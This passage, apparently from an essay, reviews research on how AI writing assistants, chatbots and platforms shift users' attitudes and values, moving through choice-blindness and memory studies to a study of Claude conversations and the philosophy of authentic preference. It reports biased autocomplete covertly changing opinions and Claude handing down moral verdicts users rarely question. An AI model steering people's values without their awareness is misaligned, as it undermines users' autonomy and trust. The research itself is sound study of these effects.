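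Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote about standardised testing in education. Those whose AI assistant favoured testing ended up nearly half a point closer to that view, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. A third group read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing, and this had less effect than the autocomplete suggestions did, so the arguments can explain only part of the influence.

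In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with criminal convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time the researchers had recorded participants' attitudes weeks earlier, so they could measure how far each person's views moved. People who used a biased assistant moved towards its position, and the control group did not.

In the first experiment, about 30% of those with an assistant accepted none of its words, yet their attitudes shifted too. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, offer a plausible explanation. They replayed 19 people's writing sessions to them and asked what they had been thinking at each point, and they also analysed records of 1,291 sessions. A suggestion often appeared before the writer had worked out what she wanted to say, so she judged the suggestion instead of searching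 her memory for ideas. If she liked its general direction, she might elaborate on it in her own words. Topics the assistant had suggested were more likely to appear in the final essay, even after the researchers allowed for text that people had accepted directly.

The violinist might begin her letter "I have been thinking about the quartet", and the assistant suggests adding that she has outgrown it. She deletes the phrase because it sounds unkind, but the suggestion still leads her to write, in her own words, about how she has developed as a player, when she might otherwise have written about the quartet's first tour.

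Writers in this study felt fully in control because they could edit the text. They could indeed reject any sentence, but this did little to protect them against a change of subject. In the 2023 experiment, only 30% of the people whose views the assistant contradicted noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, as did only 10% of those whose views it supported. These figures are better evidence of unawareness than the likability ratings from Hong Kong, because the researchers asked about bias directly.

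In the second *Science Advances* experiment, the researchers told some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards. Dolan reports that neither measure reduced the shift in people's attitudes. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American, "Their attitudes about the issues still shifted." He calls the influence "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

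People who kept their new attitude after learning of the bias did not necessarily endorse it. They had the information they needed to reconsider, but most participants did not believe that the assistant had influenced them at all. Someone who thinks that a warning applies only to other people has not used it to examine her own opinion. To endorse the change, she would arguably have to accept that her opinion had moved and then decide that she was happy with her new opinion.

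### Why some effects lasted longer than others

Five minutes of persuasion had an effect two weeks later, while ten minutes with a "thinking partner" had none by the next task. This is probably partly because the persuasive chatbots gave people reasons for a definite conclusion and the thinking partner offered no conclusion. People can remember a conclusion, or work it out again from the reasons.

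The follow-ups also differed. In both persuasion experiments, participants returned to the cases they had discussed, while Rahman and colleagues gave people a new dilemma and then asked about their general priorities. The researchers distinguish a person's overall ordering of values, which usually changes over years, from the values active during a particular judgment. Talking about a promotion may bring ambition to mind for a while. If this explanation is right, the effect should fade when the conversation moves on.

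The experiments measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other. The Hong Kong study measured verdicts on particular acts, and the writing experiments measured attitudes to public issues only minutes after people finished writing. Lyu and colleagues measured a general tendency in moral reasoning, but used only one set of dilemmas. Only Rahman and colleagues measured how people ranked their values, and the effect they found had gone by the end of the session. None of the experiments shows a lasting change in a person's whole set of values.

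Such a change may still be possible. Rahman and colleagues mention an earlier experiment, without AI, in which a single 30-minute exercise designed to change people's values had effects that were still detectable four weeks later. A chatbot with the same purpose might do as well or better. People also return to their chatbots far more often than to a laboratory, and these experiments don't show whether repeated small shifts add up or whether people get used to them. Records of ordinary use, such as the 1.5 million Claude conversations analysed by researchers, cover far more people but lack random assignment.

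A temporary shift can also matter if a person makes an important decision while it lasts. Suppose talking to a chatbot makes the violinist a little more ambitious for an hour, and she sends her letter of resignation during that time. Her old priorities may return by the next morning, but she has already resigned from the quartet. If she then spends her days with people who are building audiences, her new surroundings may change her values in ways the conversation did not.

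## Why a changed preference feels like one's own

Suppose the violinist does resign from the quartet, and two years later a pupil asks her why. She may sincerely say that she had always wanted to play for a larger audience and was slow to admit it. Psychologists have studied several ordinary processes that could lead her to say this even if she had no such wish before she joined the platform.

The processes fit together roughly as follows. Her feed shows her the cellist's clips, and she watches them. She notices how much she watches and concludes that she must care about audiences. When friends ask about it, she gives reasons, and giving them may strengthen the conclusion. After a while she remembers having felt this way all along. Because she thinks the change is an improvement, she sees it as a discovery about who she really is. She also doesn't expect to change much more, so she treats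 the matter as settled. By then she sincerely endorses her interest in audiences.

This order is reconstructed from experiments that examined each step separately, in different people, and mostly without a feed or a chatbot.

### Learning what one likes from what one does

The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people often learn their own attitudes much as they learn other people's, by observing behaviour and inferring what attitude would explain it. OpenTextBC's *Changing attitudes by changing behavior* gives the example of Joachim, who is unsure how he feels about schoolwork and music, so he looks at how he has been spending his time. The violinist might similarly notice that she watched forty clips about audience growth this week.

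In a 1963 experiment, Elliot Aronson and Merrill Carlsmith told young children not to play with a toy they liked. They gave some children a mild warning and others a severe threat. Those who left the toy alone after a mild warning later liked it less. On Bem's account, they concluded that they could not have wanted it much, since so little had kept them away from it. The severely threatened children could obviously explain their behaviour by the threat, so they drew no such conclusion.

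If that is right, a feed could easily prompt this kind of inference. It shows the violinist a clip without threatening or paying her, so when she asks herself why she watched, her own taste is the explanation that comes to mind. This extrapolates from children and toys, although Hao reasoned similarly about his recommendations.

Bem thought people infer their attitudes from their behavior only when their internal cues are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable" (quoted in Greenwald 1975). A man who feels disgusted after an hour of scrolling doesn't need to count the videos to know what he thinks of them. This may be why the regretful violinist never comes to feel that her interest in the figures is her own. She watches as much as the others do, but her attachment to playing well is strong enough that she knows the figures are not what she cares about.

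A rival theory explains the toy experiment by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their behaviour conflicts with their attitudes. On this theory, the children felt uneasy about giving up a good toy for such a weak reason, and relieved the unease by liking the toy less. Greenwald describes how psychologists tried to test between the theories by reminding people of their original attitude. Dissonance theory predicts that the reminder will increase the change, because it makes the conflict stronger, while Bem's theory predicts that it will reduce the change, because someone with a clear attitude has less to infer. Greenwald considered such tests inconclusive. On either theory the violinist would experience the new attitude as hers, but only dissonance theory implies that she would have felt some conflict as her attitude changed.

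### Defending a choice one did not make

If people infer their attitudes from what they have done, a false report of what they did could mislead them about their attitudes. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to give people such reports. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed participants the one they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it.

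Participants noticed the swap at once in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Even after the researchers added every case in which someone later claimed to have suspected something, the figure was no more than 26%. Participants detected the swap no more often when the two faces looked very different, but somewhat more often when they could look for as long as they liked.

The researchers call this choice blindness. They had independent raters compare the reasons participants gave for their real choices with those they gave for choices they had not made. The raters found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence. Some participants cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. A few described the face they had picked, for example by praising a woman's smile when the woman in the photo they were shown looked solemn, so the original choice still influenced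 some explanations.

Few people care deeply which of two strangers is prettier, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried a similar trick with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements, including one that governments should forbid mass surveillance of email. When participants turned the page over the clipboard, a patch of glue pulled off a slip of paper and exposed reversed versions of two statements. Someone who had agreed that governments should forbid surveillance now appeared to have agreed that they should permit it.

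Of the participants, 69% accepted at least one of the two reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. People corrected reversals of extreme ratings more often than reversals of moderate ones, but they still missed 31% of the reversals when they had marked the end of the scale. Those who described their moral opinions as strong in general were no better at noticing the reversals.

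Other experiments have reproduced the basic effect, but its consequences vary. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment run during a Swedish election campaign. The researchers altered people's answers about issues that divided the two main coalitions, and participants detected at most 22% of the alterations. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar study in Argentina, run in person and online. Unlike the Swedish researchers, Rieznik and colleagues found no change in voting intentions. Their participants were also less confident about altered answers than about genuine ones, even when they had not noticed the alteration. Rieznik and colleagues interpret this as unconscious detection. Another possible explanation is that people are more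 likely to miss changes to opinions they never held firmly.

### Whether the altered answer lasts

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) provides the most direct evidence that a device can start this process. Using a tablet instead of the clipboard, participants rated 12 political proposals, such as free homework help for all schoolchildren, and then went over four of their answers with an experimenter. The tablet's software had moved two of those four answers to the other side of the scale. The researchers ran the experiment with 140 people at Lund University and repeated it with 232.

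Participants accepted about half of the altered answers in both experiments. When they rated the same proposals again on paper a few minutes later, 73% of the ratings that followed an accepted alteration were on the altered side in the first experiment, and 67% in the second. A week later, the figures were 41% and 47%. By that time, 12% and 17% of the answers that the software had not altered had changed sides.

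These percentages overstate the effect of the false report. People tended to accept alterations to opinions they were less sure of, and those opinions might have drifted anyway. A fairer comparison includes all the altered answers, even those that participants corrected, because the software chose at random which answers to alter. On a 100-point scale, the altered answers moved about 12 or 13 points further towards the false position than the unaltered ones. After a week, the difference was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second. A false report of one's own opinion can therefore still affect that opinion a week later, but only modestly on average.

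Half of the participants also had to explain their answers aloud. Participants who accepted an alteration shifted about ten points further if they gave reasons than if they merely confirmed the answer. Strandberg and colleagues conclude that inventing reasons for an opinion helps to entrench it. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Participants who had to explain themselves corrected slightly more alterations, so those who still accepted them may have been more easily swayed. Across all altered answers, giving reasons made no significant difference to the shift. In the second experiment, participants who accepted an alteration did not shift reliably further if they spent longer explaining the answer. Those who corrected one did shift further towards the false answer the longer they spent on it, but that time included making the correction.

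Preferences between faces seem to be less durable. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, studied whether people come to prefer a face they have been misled into thinking they chose. According to Strandberg and colleagues, they did at first, but the effect was gone a week later. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people can also make the opposite error. Participants confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted if they had reached it by the wrong movement, and this too changed their later preferences.

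*Depolarizing American voters*, a study of the same trick with Democrats and Republicans, offers an explanation close to Bem's, in which participants treat their survey answers as behaviour and infer the reasons behind them. A platform might influence the violinist in a similar way by sending her a yearly summary saying that she "loves going viral". The tablet experiments make this plausible, but they concerned opinions about public policy, and the software told people something false. A summary of her viewing would usually be true, so she would have even less reason to question it.

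### Remembering the new view as the old one

Someone who accepts an altered answer is mistaken about what she said a few minutes ago, but people also misremember their earlier attitudes when no one has tricked them. In a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman, described in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018), high-school students gave their opinions on bussing pupils to different schools for racial integration. They then discussed the subject in small groups of like-minded students. Each group also included a confederate of the researchers, who argued strongly for the opposite side. Students tended to move towards the confederate's position. When they tried to recall their original opinions, their answers were closer to what they now thought than to what they had first said.

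Wolfe and Williams measured this error more closely. They recruited 128 students with fairly firm views about whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. Seven to eleven weeks after first rating their belief, the students read a text that argued for one side. They then rated their belief again and tried to remember their original rating.

On the scale the researchers used for the comparison, 1 is the most extreme form of a student's original view and 9 is the opposite extreme. Students who read a text that contradicted them started at an average of 2.23 and ended at 4.02, but they remembered starting at 3.58. The share of the change that was missing from their memory was

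(3.58 − 2.23) / (4.02 − 2.23) = 1.35 / 1.79 ≈ 0.75.

In a second experiment with 117 students, the averages were 2.18, 3.92 and 3.48, which again gives about 0.75. So these students noticed roughly a quarter of their change of mind.

Persuasion does not explain all of this error. The students stated their current belief just before trying to recall the old one, which may have pulled their recollection towards the present. Students whose text agreed with them also remembered being more moderate than they had been, by 0.42 points in each experiment, but this was a little under a third of the error among students who had read an opposing text. The error was unrelated to how well students remembered the text, so careful reading seems to offer no protection.

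The psychologist Michael Ross explained such errors by suggesting that people reconstruct their past attitudes from what they think now and whether they believe they are likely to have changed. Someone who assumes she has been steady will remember too little change, while someone who assumes she has grown may remember too much. The glad violinist, who says she spent years hiding in the practice room, could be overestimating how much she has changed.

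The spanking experiments concerned a belief about whether spanking works, not a basic preference, although Wolfe and Williams cite similar errors about political opinions and satisfaction with a romantic partner. Their students read an essay chosen by the researchers, so applying the result to a feed is also an extrapolation. It is fairly safe because Ross's explanation doesn't depend on what caused the change. A slow change over a year would probably be harder to notice than one in a single sitting.

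### Calling an improvement one's true self

Someone who remembers that she has changed may still feel that the new want was in her all along, waiting to come out. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe studied when people see a change this way. In their 2014 experiments, participants read about someone whose character had changed, such as a neglectful parent or a bad boyfriend, and said whether the new behaviour came from his "true self" or from a "surface self" that he had learned from other people. Participants were more likely to credit the true self when the change was morally good.

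In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated two of these experiments with 803 Americans. In the original experiment, which had 130 participants, whether a change was good or bad accounted for 39% of the variation in people's choices that other factors in the analysis did not explain. In the replication, it accounted for 20%, which is still a large effect.

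The other experiment compared liberals with conservatives. Each group was more inclined to see the true self in changes that fitted its own politics. This effect explained only 4% of the variation in the original study of 201 people, but 35% in the replication. It implies that two observers could disagree about whether a change in someone reflected his true self simply because they disagree about politics.

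If people judge themselves in the same way, the glad violinist may feel that she has found her real self because she believes playing for listeners is better than playing alone. That feeling then doesn't give her a second reason to trust the change, because it mostly reflects her approval of it. The regretful violinist, who thinks the change is for the worse, sees the same year as something that happened to her.

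Applying these results to her goes beyond the evidence in two ways. The participants judged strangers who were "different from you in almost every way", not themselves, though Lee and Feldman also cite research in which people regard their own true selves as good. The stories also were not about changes caused by technology, but the theory suggests that the cause would matter little. According to *Addiction, Identity, Morality*, the theory implies that a man who became a better person through addiction to an illegal drug should seem less changed than one whom the drug made worse.

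### Expecting to stay the same

Someone who thinks she has found her true self has little reason to expect further change, and perhaps most people expect little anyway. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed over the past ten years or would change over the next ten. At every age, people reported a lot of past change and predicted much less for the future. The researchers recruited most participants through the website of a French television programme.

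Critics questioned whether this was an illusion. The best test would be to record people's predictions and check them ten years later. Quoidbach and colleagues instead compared younger people's predictions with older people's memories, and Jarrett (2013) objected in *The "end of history illusion" illusion* that memories do not measure actual change. Live Science's *You May Not Recognize Yourself in 10 Years* reports that the researchers had checked the memories against data from 3,808 people who filled in personality questionnaires in the mid-1990s and again about ten years later. The measured change in that group was very close to the change participants in the new study remembered.

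That check covered personality but not values or preferences. If people misremember their values as Wolfe and Williams's students misremembered their beliefs, they will report too little past change, and the true gap between predicted and actual change will be larger than it looks. If they exaggerate how much they have grown, the true gap will be smaller than it looks.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a different objection, which Berreby describes. A person can expect to change without being able to say how. Suppose that each of her five favourite things, such as her favourite food and her favourite band, has a 30% chance of being different in ten years. Her best guess about each one is that it will stay the same, but the chance that at least one will change is

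1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83.

Saying "no change" five times would then be reasonable. According to Berreby, only the personality study avoids this problem, because it asked about past and future change in the same terms.

People may also predict their own change fairly accurately in some areas. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* found that adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open over the past ten years but did not expect to become more so, which matches how openness typically develops. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (2026) compared people's expectations with data from studies that tracked the same individuals over time. People underestimated change in the main personality traits in 90% to 100% of comparisons, but in self and identity in only 14% to 36%. Values are arguably closer to identity than to traits such as extraversion,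 so the end-of-history illusion is the weakest part of the sequence, at least as an explanation of why people trust their new values.

If the illusion does extend to values, its main effect may come before a person starts using a technology. A violinist who doesn't expect to change has no reason to write down what she wants from music before she opens an account, so later she will have only her memory to consult. This too is an extrapolation, because the predictions these researchers collected did not involve technology.

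### What the feeling is evidence of

The glad violinist and the steered violinist could both go through this sequence, and both would feel that their interest in audiences was their own. The feeling therefore says little about where the interest came from. Suppose, with invented figures, that a platform produced half of a person's new wants, and that 70% of these feel native to her, compared with 90% of the others. If a want feels native, the probability that it did not come from the platform is

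0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 0.56,

barely more than the 0.5 she could have assumed without consulting her feelings. If a want feels foreign, the probability that it did come from the platform is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75.

Judging by these figures, a sense of alienation is the better clue. But people who use chatbots and writing assistants often don't feel alienated, since most don't notice the influence.

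A defender of the endorsement account can accept all of this. On Frankfurt's theory, a want is a person's own because of how it relates to her other attitudes now, and she need not know where it came from. People are often wrong about the history of what they love. A man may believe that he loves the sea because of a childhood holiday that his sister made up, and still love it. The violinist, too, may be wrong about when she first wanted an audience and still want to be moved by that desire today.

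The reply is right that a mistake about the past doesn't by itself make a want less one's own. But some of these experiments also raise doubts about whether people have settled attitudes in the present. If someone can sincerely defend the opposite of what she said a few minutes ago, her saying that she endorses something doesn't prove that she has a settled attitude. There is less doubt about firmly held attitudes, because people corrected alterations to those more often. A defender should therefore want more than one sincere answer before concluding that a person endorses a value, and might ask whether she gives the same answer on different days and acts on it when that means giving something up.

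Endorsement can also rest on a false memory. The violinist might approve of her interest in audiences because she believes she has always had it. If she then found an early post with a caption saying the clip was only for a friend, she might be dismayed, which would suggest that her approval depended on the mistake. A theory based only on present attitudes can discount such approval, since Watson already asks what a person would say in a moment free of self-deception. But she might instead laugh at how timid she used to be and keep filming. The steered violinist would probably laugh too, and the defender's reply leaves open whether it matters that the platform taught her to.

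## What measurement can and cannot show about value change

The violinist's feelings and memory are weak evidence of where her wish for an audience came from, so a researcher might look instead at what people say while a technology is influencing them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who's in Charge?*, using about 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025.

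### What the researchers counted

They were looking for what they call situational disempowerment, the extent to which a person's beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are inauthentic to her values, or her actions do not fit her values.

In one example, a person is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might mislead her into thinking the forest is only scrubland, or draft a public comment that misstates her position. Or she might know that the forest matters but, under pressure she doesn't notice, adopt the view that economic needs should override it. Only this last case involves an inauthentic value judgment.

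To recognise that a user's value judgments have been distorted, one has to know what she already valued, and a transcript seldom shows this. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measured the potential for distortion. They compare it to a patient's dependence on a doctor, which creates an opportunity for harm even if the doctor behaves well. They rated this potential as moderate if a user regularly asked Claude to settle what was right or wrong, and as severe if she systematically handed her moral judgment over to it.

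A conversation counted as having no such potential if Claude only offered several perspectives and helped the user clarify her own values. The "thinking partners" that Rahman and colleagues tested would probably have received this rating, although they briefly changed people's answers.

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations instead of people. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and kept 110,233, or about 7%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated these on a four-level scale from none to severe.

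As a check, one person rated 50 other conversations on seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. A program that always answered "mild" would come within one level of every rating except "severe", so the second figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. The check used only one human rater, so it can't show how often two people would have agreed. In a separate test, the small model discarded about 12% of the conversations that the larger model rated as having a moderate or severe potential for distortion.

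Anthropic, which makes Claude and employs two of the paper's four authors, reports severe potential for distorted beliefs in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations. The Decoder reports corresponding figures of 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use. The 8% covers all three together, so it doesn't show how often Claude might distort value judgments in particular. Where value judgments were at risk, users typically asked for a verdict, such as whether they had been wrong in a quarrel. Claude often judged somebody's character in reply, and users rarely pushed back.

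### Why a count of zero is not reassuring

The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720), distorted actions in 0.018% (about 270), and no distorted value judgments.

These figures are not comparable, because the researchers used a different test for each. A distorted belief had to be false or unfounded, but the user did not have to regret it, and most users went on believing it. A distorted action counted only if the user regretted it or recognised that it did not reflect her own judgment. A value judgment counted only if she adopted a value from the conversation and later disavowed it because Claude had influenced her. If she felt relieved and said she had made up her own mind, the change counted as legitimate development under the instructions.

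Suppose a chatbot had given all three violinists their interest in audiences. The glad violinist and the steered one would both say they had grown, so neither would count. The regretful violinist would count only if she complained about the change in the same conversation and blamed the chatbot. The criterion is close to the endorsement account, since it excludes any change the person endorses. Someone who doubts that the steered violinist's gladness makes her new interest authentic therefore can't treat the zero as evidence about people like her.

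The researchers had few obvious alternatives. A user's belief that her neighbour is spying on her through the television is true or false whatever she thinks of it. But there is no similar independent check on whether she ought to care more about ambition than loyalty, at least if her own values are the standard.

The need for disavowal can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers found some regretted actions, which had to meet a similar requirement. Timing may explain much of the difference. Someone who sends her boyfriend a message that Claude wrote may get a furious reply within the hour and come back to complain, but if she gradually comes to think less of loyalty, she may take years to regret it and may never connect the change with a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues point out that people can lose themselves in a relationship and recognise it only years later.

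A rough calculation shows how little the zero rules out. The researchers analysed 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgments. Suppose that in one in twenty of these, or about 394, the user adopted a value that she would reject if she understood what had happened. If one in a thousand of those users said so before the conversation ended, the expected number of cases would be

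394 × 0.001 ≈ 0.39,

and the chance of finding none would be e^(−0.39), or about 68%. If one in fifty had said so, there would have been about eight cases, and a count of zero would be very surprising. The result is therefore some evidence against frequent, prompt complaints, provided that the classifier could recognise them.

It is uncertain whether the classifier could do this, because the researchers found no genuine example to test it on. That is hard to reconcile with the approval ratings they report for conversations with distorted value judgments in a separate set of user feedback, which imply that the classifier flagged some there.

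That feedback came from more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. About 80% of the ratings were positive. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, whether of beliefs, value judgments or actions. It was lower when users had come to regret an action or a value, as expected, since regret was part of the definition.

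So people don't seem to find such conversations unpleasant at the time. But users choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer. A thumbs-up is also weaker than endorsement. If the violinist gives one to a chatbot that tells her to leave her quartet, she likes the advice that evening, but she may not have considered whether she wants to be someone who follows it.

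### Why comparing before and after can mislead

Following the same people for a year would give a researcher more evidence than single conversations, but it would not by itself show what effect the technology had. The platform's effect on the violinist is the difference between her values now and her baseline, the values she would have had by now without it. Nobody can observe that baseline, and her values a year ago are a poor substitute because she might have come to want larger audiences anyway, after a new job or a fortieth birthday.

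Sharma and colleagues faced a similar problem when they found that the potential for distortion had risen in the feedback data, particularly after May 2025. New versions of Claude came out around then, but users may also have become more willing to confide in it, or different people may have started giving feedback.

The violinist's choices can't serve as the missing baseline, because they help produce her preferences as well as reveal them. Franklin and colleagues also cite Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed formally that, without normative assumptions, an observer cannot work out from behaviour both what a person wants and how rationally she pursues it. If the violinist watches clips for three hours, she may love them and be choosing well, or she may prefer to practise and be choosing badly. Watching her for another hundred evenings would not show which is true unless the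 observer assumed something about what counts as choosing well.

Researchers can ask her instead, but Franklin and colleagues note that the wording of a question can influence the answer. The questionnaire might even change her values. A musician who has never considered whether she wants an audience may form an opinion because a survey asks her every month. To check for this, researchers can use a Solomon four-group design. They give the first questionnaire to a random half of the people who use the technology and a random half of those who don't, and give everyone the last one. If people who took the first questionnaire answer the last one differently from those who didn't, the first questionnaire affected their answers. The drawback is that half the participants have no starting score.

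People may also come to use a rating scale differently. Suppose that before she joins the platform, the violinist takes "a large audience" to mean a full church and rates its importance at 5 out of 7. A year later she takes it to mean a hundred thousand viewers and again answers 5, so her rating is the same although she now wants a much larger audience.

Researchers in health and education use the term "response shift" for changes in a person's standards, in what she takes a question to mean, and in which things matter most to her. A study of how well patients feel may need to correct for all three, but a study of values is meant to measure changes in what matters most.

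One way to detect a changed standard is to have her rate the same fictional musician both times, say a cellist who plays to fifty people every month. If she rates the cellist's interest in audiences at 5 the first time and 3 the second, her own interest has probably increased, even though she still rates it at 5. Asking her to rate her former self again from memory would be less reliable, since people tend to remember their old views as closer to their present ones than they were.

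A comparison group doesn't help much if the technology has also influenced the people in it. Suppose a platform has raised its users' interest in audiences by 0.5 points, and the interest of musicians who don't use it has risen by 0.4 points because their teachers and colleagues use it. Comparing the two groups gives a difference of 0.1 points, which misses most of the platform's effect. Researchers could instead introduce a new platform to some towns or conservatories before others and compare whole communities, but it is too late to do this for a platform that nearly everyone already uses.

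### How many people a study needs

Small changes are hard to detect even with a good comparison group. Let d be the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores spread. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is roughly

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.68 / d².

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, which means accepting a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d if it exists. For a shift of 0.4 standard deviations, each group needs

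15.68 / 0.4² = 98 people,

and for a shift of 0.05,

15.68 / 0.05² ≈ 6,270 people.

The second shift is one-eighth the size of the first and takes 64 times as many people.

By this formula, the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, with about 62 people per chatbot, could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. The experiment on X's feed had 4,965 participants and could, at best, reliably detect a difference of about 0.08 standard deviations. It found no change in partisanship, but it could have missed a change smaller than that.

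A shift of 0.05 standard deviations is small on average but has a larger effect at the extremes. If interest in audiences follows a bell curve, about 2.28% of people are more than two standard deviations above the average. Moving everyone up by 0.05 raises the share above that same threshold to 2.56%, or about 2,800 more people in every million.

In practice, the required sample could be larger or smaller. If 30% of participants drop out, a study of a 0.05 shift has to start with almost 9,000 people per group. If the comparison group picks up half the effect from friends, the difference shrinks to 0.025 and each group needs about 25,000. Adjusting for participants' starting scores could halve the required sample if those scores have a correlation of about 0.7 with later ones. But this requires a questionnaire at the start, which may itself influence later answers.

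A large sample doesn't help researchers detect value change if people change in opposite directions. If a platform makes half its users care more about audiences and the other half care less by the same amount, the average change is zero however many people take part. Researchers would have to check whether scores had become more spread out, or decide in advance which groups to examine separately.

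### Designs that would tell more

Researchers could pay a random half of a platform's users to stay away for six months. If interest in having an audience faded only among those who left, the platform had probably been sustaining it. The platform might have caused the interest even if it did not fade, because people can keep the friends and habits they acquired there. Fading would not show that the interest had never been their own, since someone who leaves a choir for six months may also lose interest in singing.

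Random withdrawal provides little evidence of what people were like before they joined, so an earlier record would help. The violinist could write down what she wants from music before she opens an account. Franklin and colleagues distinguish preferences about which preferences to have from preferences about how they form, and she could record both. She might write that she would be happy to care more about listeners if this came from playing for them, but not if it came from praise selected to keep her posting.

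Such a statement would keep her later memory from distorting the evidence. But it would be limited by what she knew when she wrote it, since she can't anticipate every change and hasn't yet tried what she is judging. Writing it might also make her more attached to her old view.

A follow-up lasting years would show whether a change persists and would give regret time to appear. But people who leave a platform in disgust may also leave the study, and the remaining participants would then make users seem more content than they were. Even regret that appears after five years might come from a disapproving new teacher, and it would then need explaining as much as the gladness it replaced.

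Researchers could also ask each self to judge the other. Before joining, the violinist would read descriptions of musicians she might become, including one who lives for large audiences, and say which of them she would be glad to be. Later she would reread her statement and say whether she had been missing something when she made it. If she had hoped to become bolder and is now pleased that she has, there is little to dispute. If the change delights her now but would have dismayed her earlier self, the study can record the disagreement but can't show which self is right.

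The glad violinist and the steered one could both produce that last pattern. To separate their cases, researchers would have to vary the messages that the platform sends. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of users who receive specially selected praise are glad about their new interest in audiences, compared with 40% of users who receive plain viewing figures. If the praise never makes anyone less glad, the share of glad users in the first group who are glad because of it is

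(0.70 − 0.40) / 0.70 ≈ 0.43.

This would be strong evidence that the messages produce endorsement, but the experiment would not show which users the messages had affected. A researcher who met a glad violinist from the first group could say only that there was a 43% chance she would not have been glad without the praise.

### Whether an outsider can judge

On Frankfurt's theory, an outsider can only gather evidence about the violinist's attitudes. Colburn (2015) gives outsiders a larger role in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*. He holds that a preference is inauthentic if its true explanation is necessarily hidden from the person who has it. Someone else may know the explanation, but the person with the preference could not believe it and still hold the preference for that reason.

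The word "necessarily" matters here because a person may not know where an authentic wish came from. Colburn imagines waking up wanting to climb Ben Nevis without knowing why. Perhaps he saw a photograph of the mountain and forgot it. He could learn this and still want to climb, so the wish is not inauthentic. Likewise, evidence that the violinist doesn't know where her interest in audiences came from would not be enough to show that the interest is inauthentic.

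Colburn contrasts this with an old story, which its source later admitted was false, about a cinema that flashed advertisements for ice cream too briefly for anyone to notice. If someone tells a member of the audience that the advertisements made her want ice cream, her desire may disappear. It may persist because she has other reasons for it, in which case Colburn thinks the advertisements were probably not the explanation. Or she may be unable to get rid of it and come to regard it as an unwanted craving.

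This suggests a test for the steered violinist. Someone could show her the messages her platform selected and those it discarded, and explain how it chose between them. If she stopped being glad about her interest in audiences, that would be good evidence that her gladness had depended on not knowing this. The test is more informative than asking her again whether she approves.

The result could still mislead. Colburn's definition requires the person to believe the explanation, so someone who hears it and dismisses it has not passed the test. People warned about a biased writing assistant may have done this. A person might also give up a preference out of anger at having been manipulated, even though she had good reasons of her own for it.

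The test also requires the outsider to know the true explanation, but an experiment on thousands of users gives only a probability for any one of them. The platform's records would help because they show which messages the violinist received and what she did next, but they don't show how she would have felt without the messages.

If a violinist learned the truth about how her interest in audiences arose, believed it and was still glad of the interest for reasons of her own, Colburn and Frankfurt could agree that it was authentic. They would disagree about a violinist who would stop being glad if she knew, but is never told. Frankfurt's theory counts her interest as her own and Colburn's does not. Telling her is the most direct way for a researcher to find out whether she would stop being glad, but she would then no longer be in the unaware state that the theories disagree about.

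## Whether endorsement still counts when it was itself produced

The steered violinist easily meets the standard of the endorsement account, since she approves of being moved by her wish for an audience. But the platform's messages gave her the approval as well as the wish, and many philosophers would say that this counts against it. Their objection runs as follows:

1. An influence can give a person a new value and also her approval of being moved by it.
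2. On the endorsement account, a value is authentically a person's own if she approves of being moved by it.
3. The account therefore counts the new value as authentically hers.
4. But a value that arrives in this way is not authentically hers.
5. So approval is not enough to make a value authentic.

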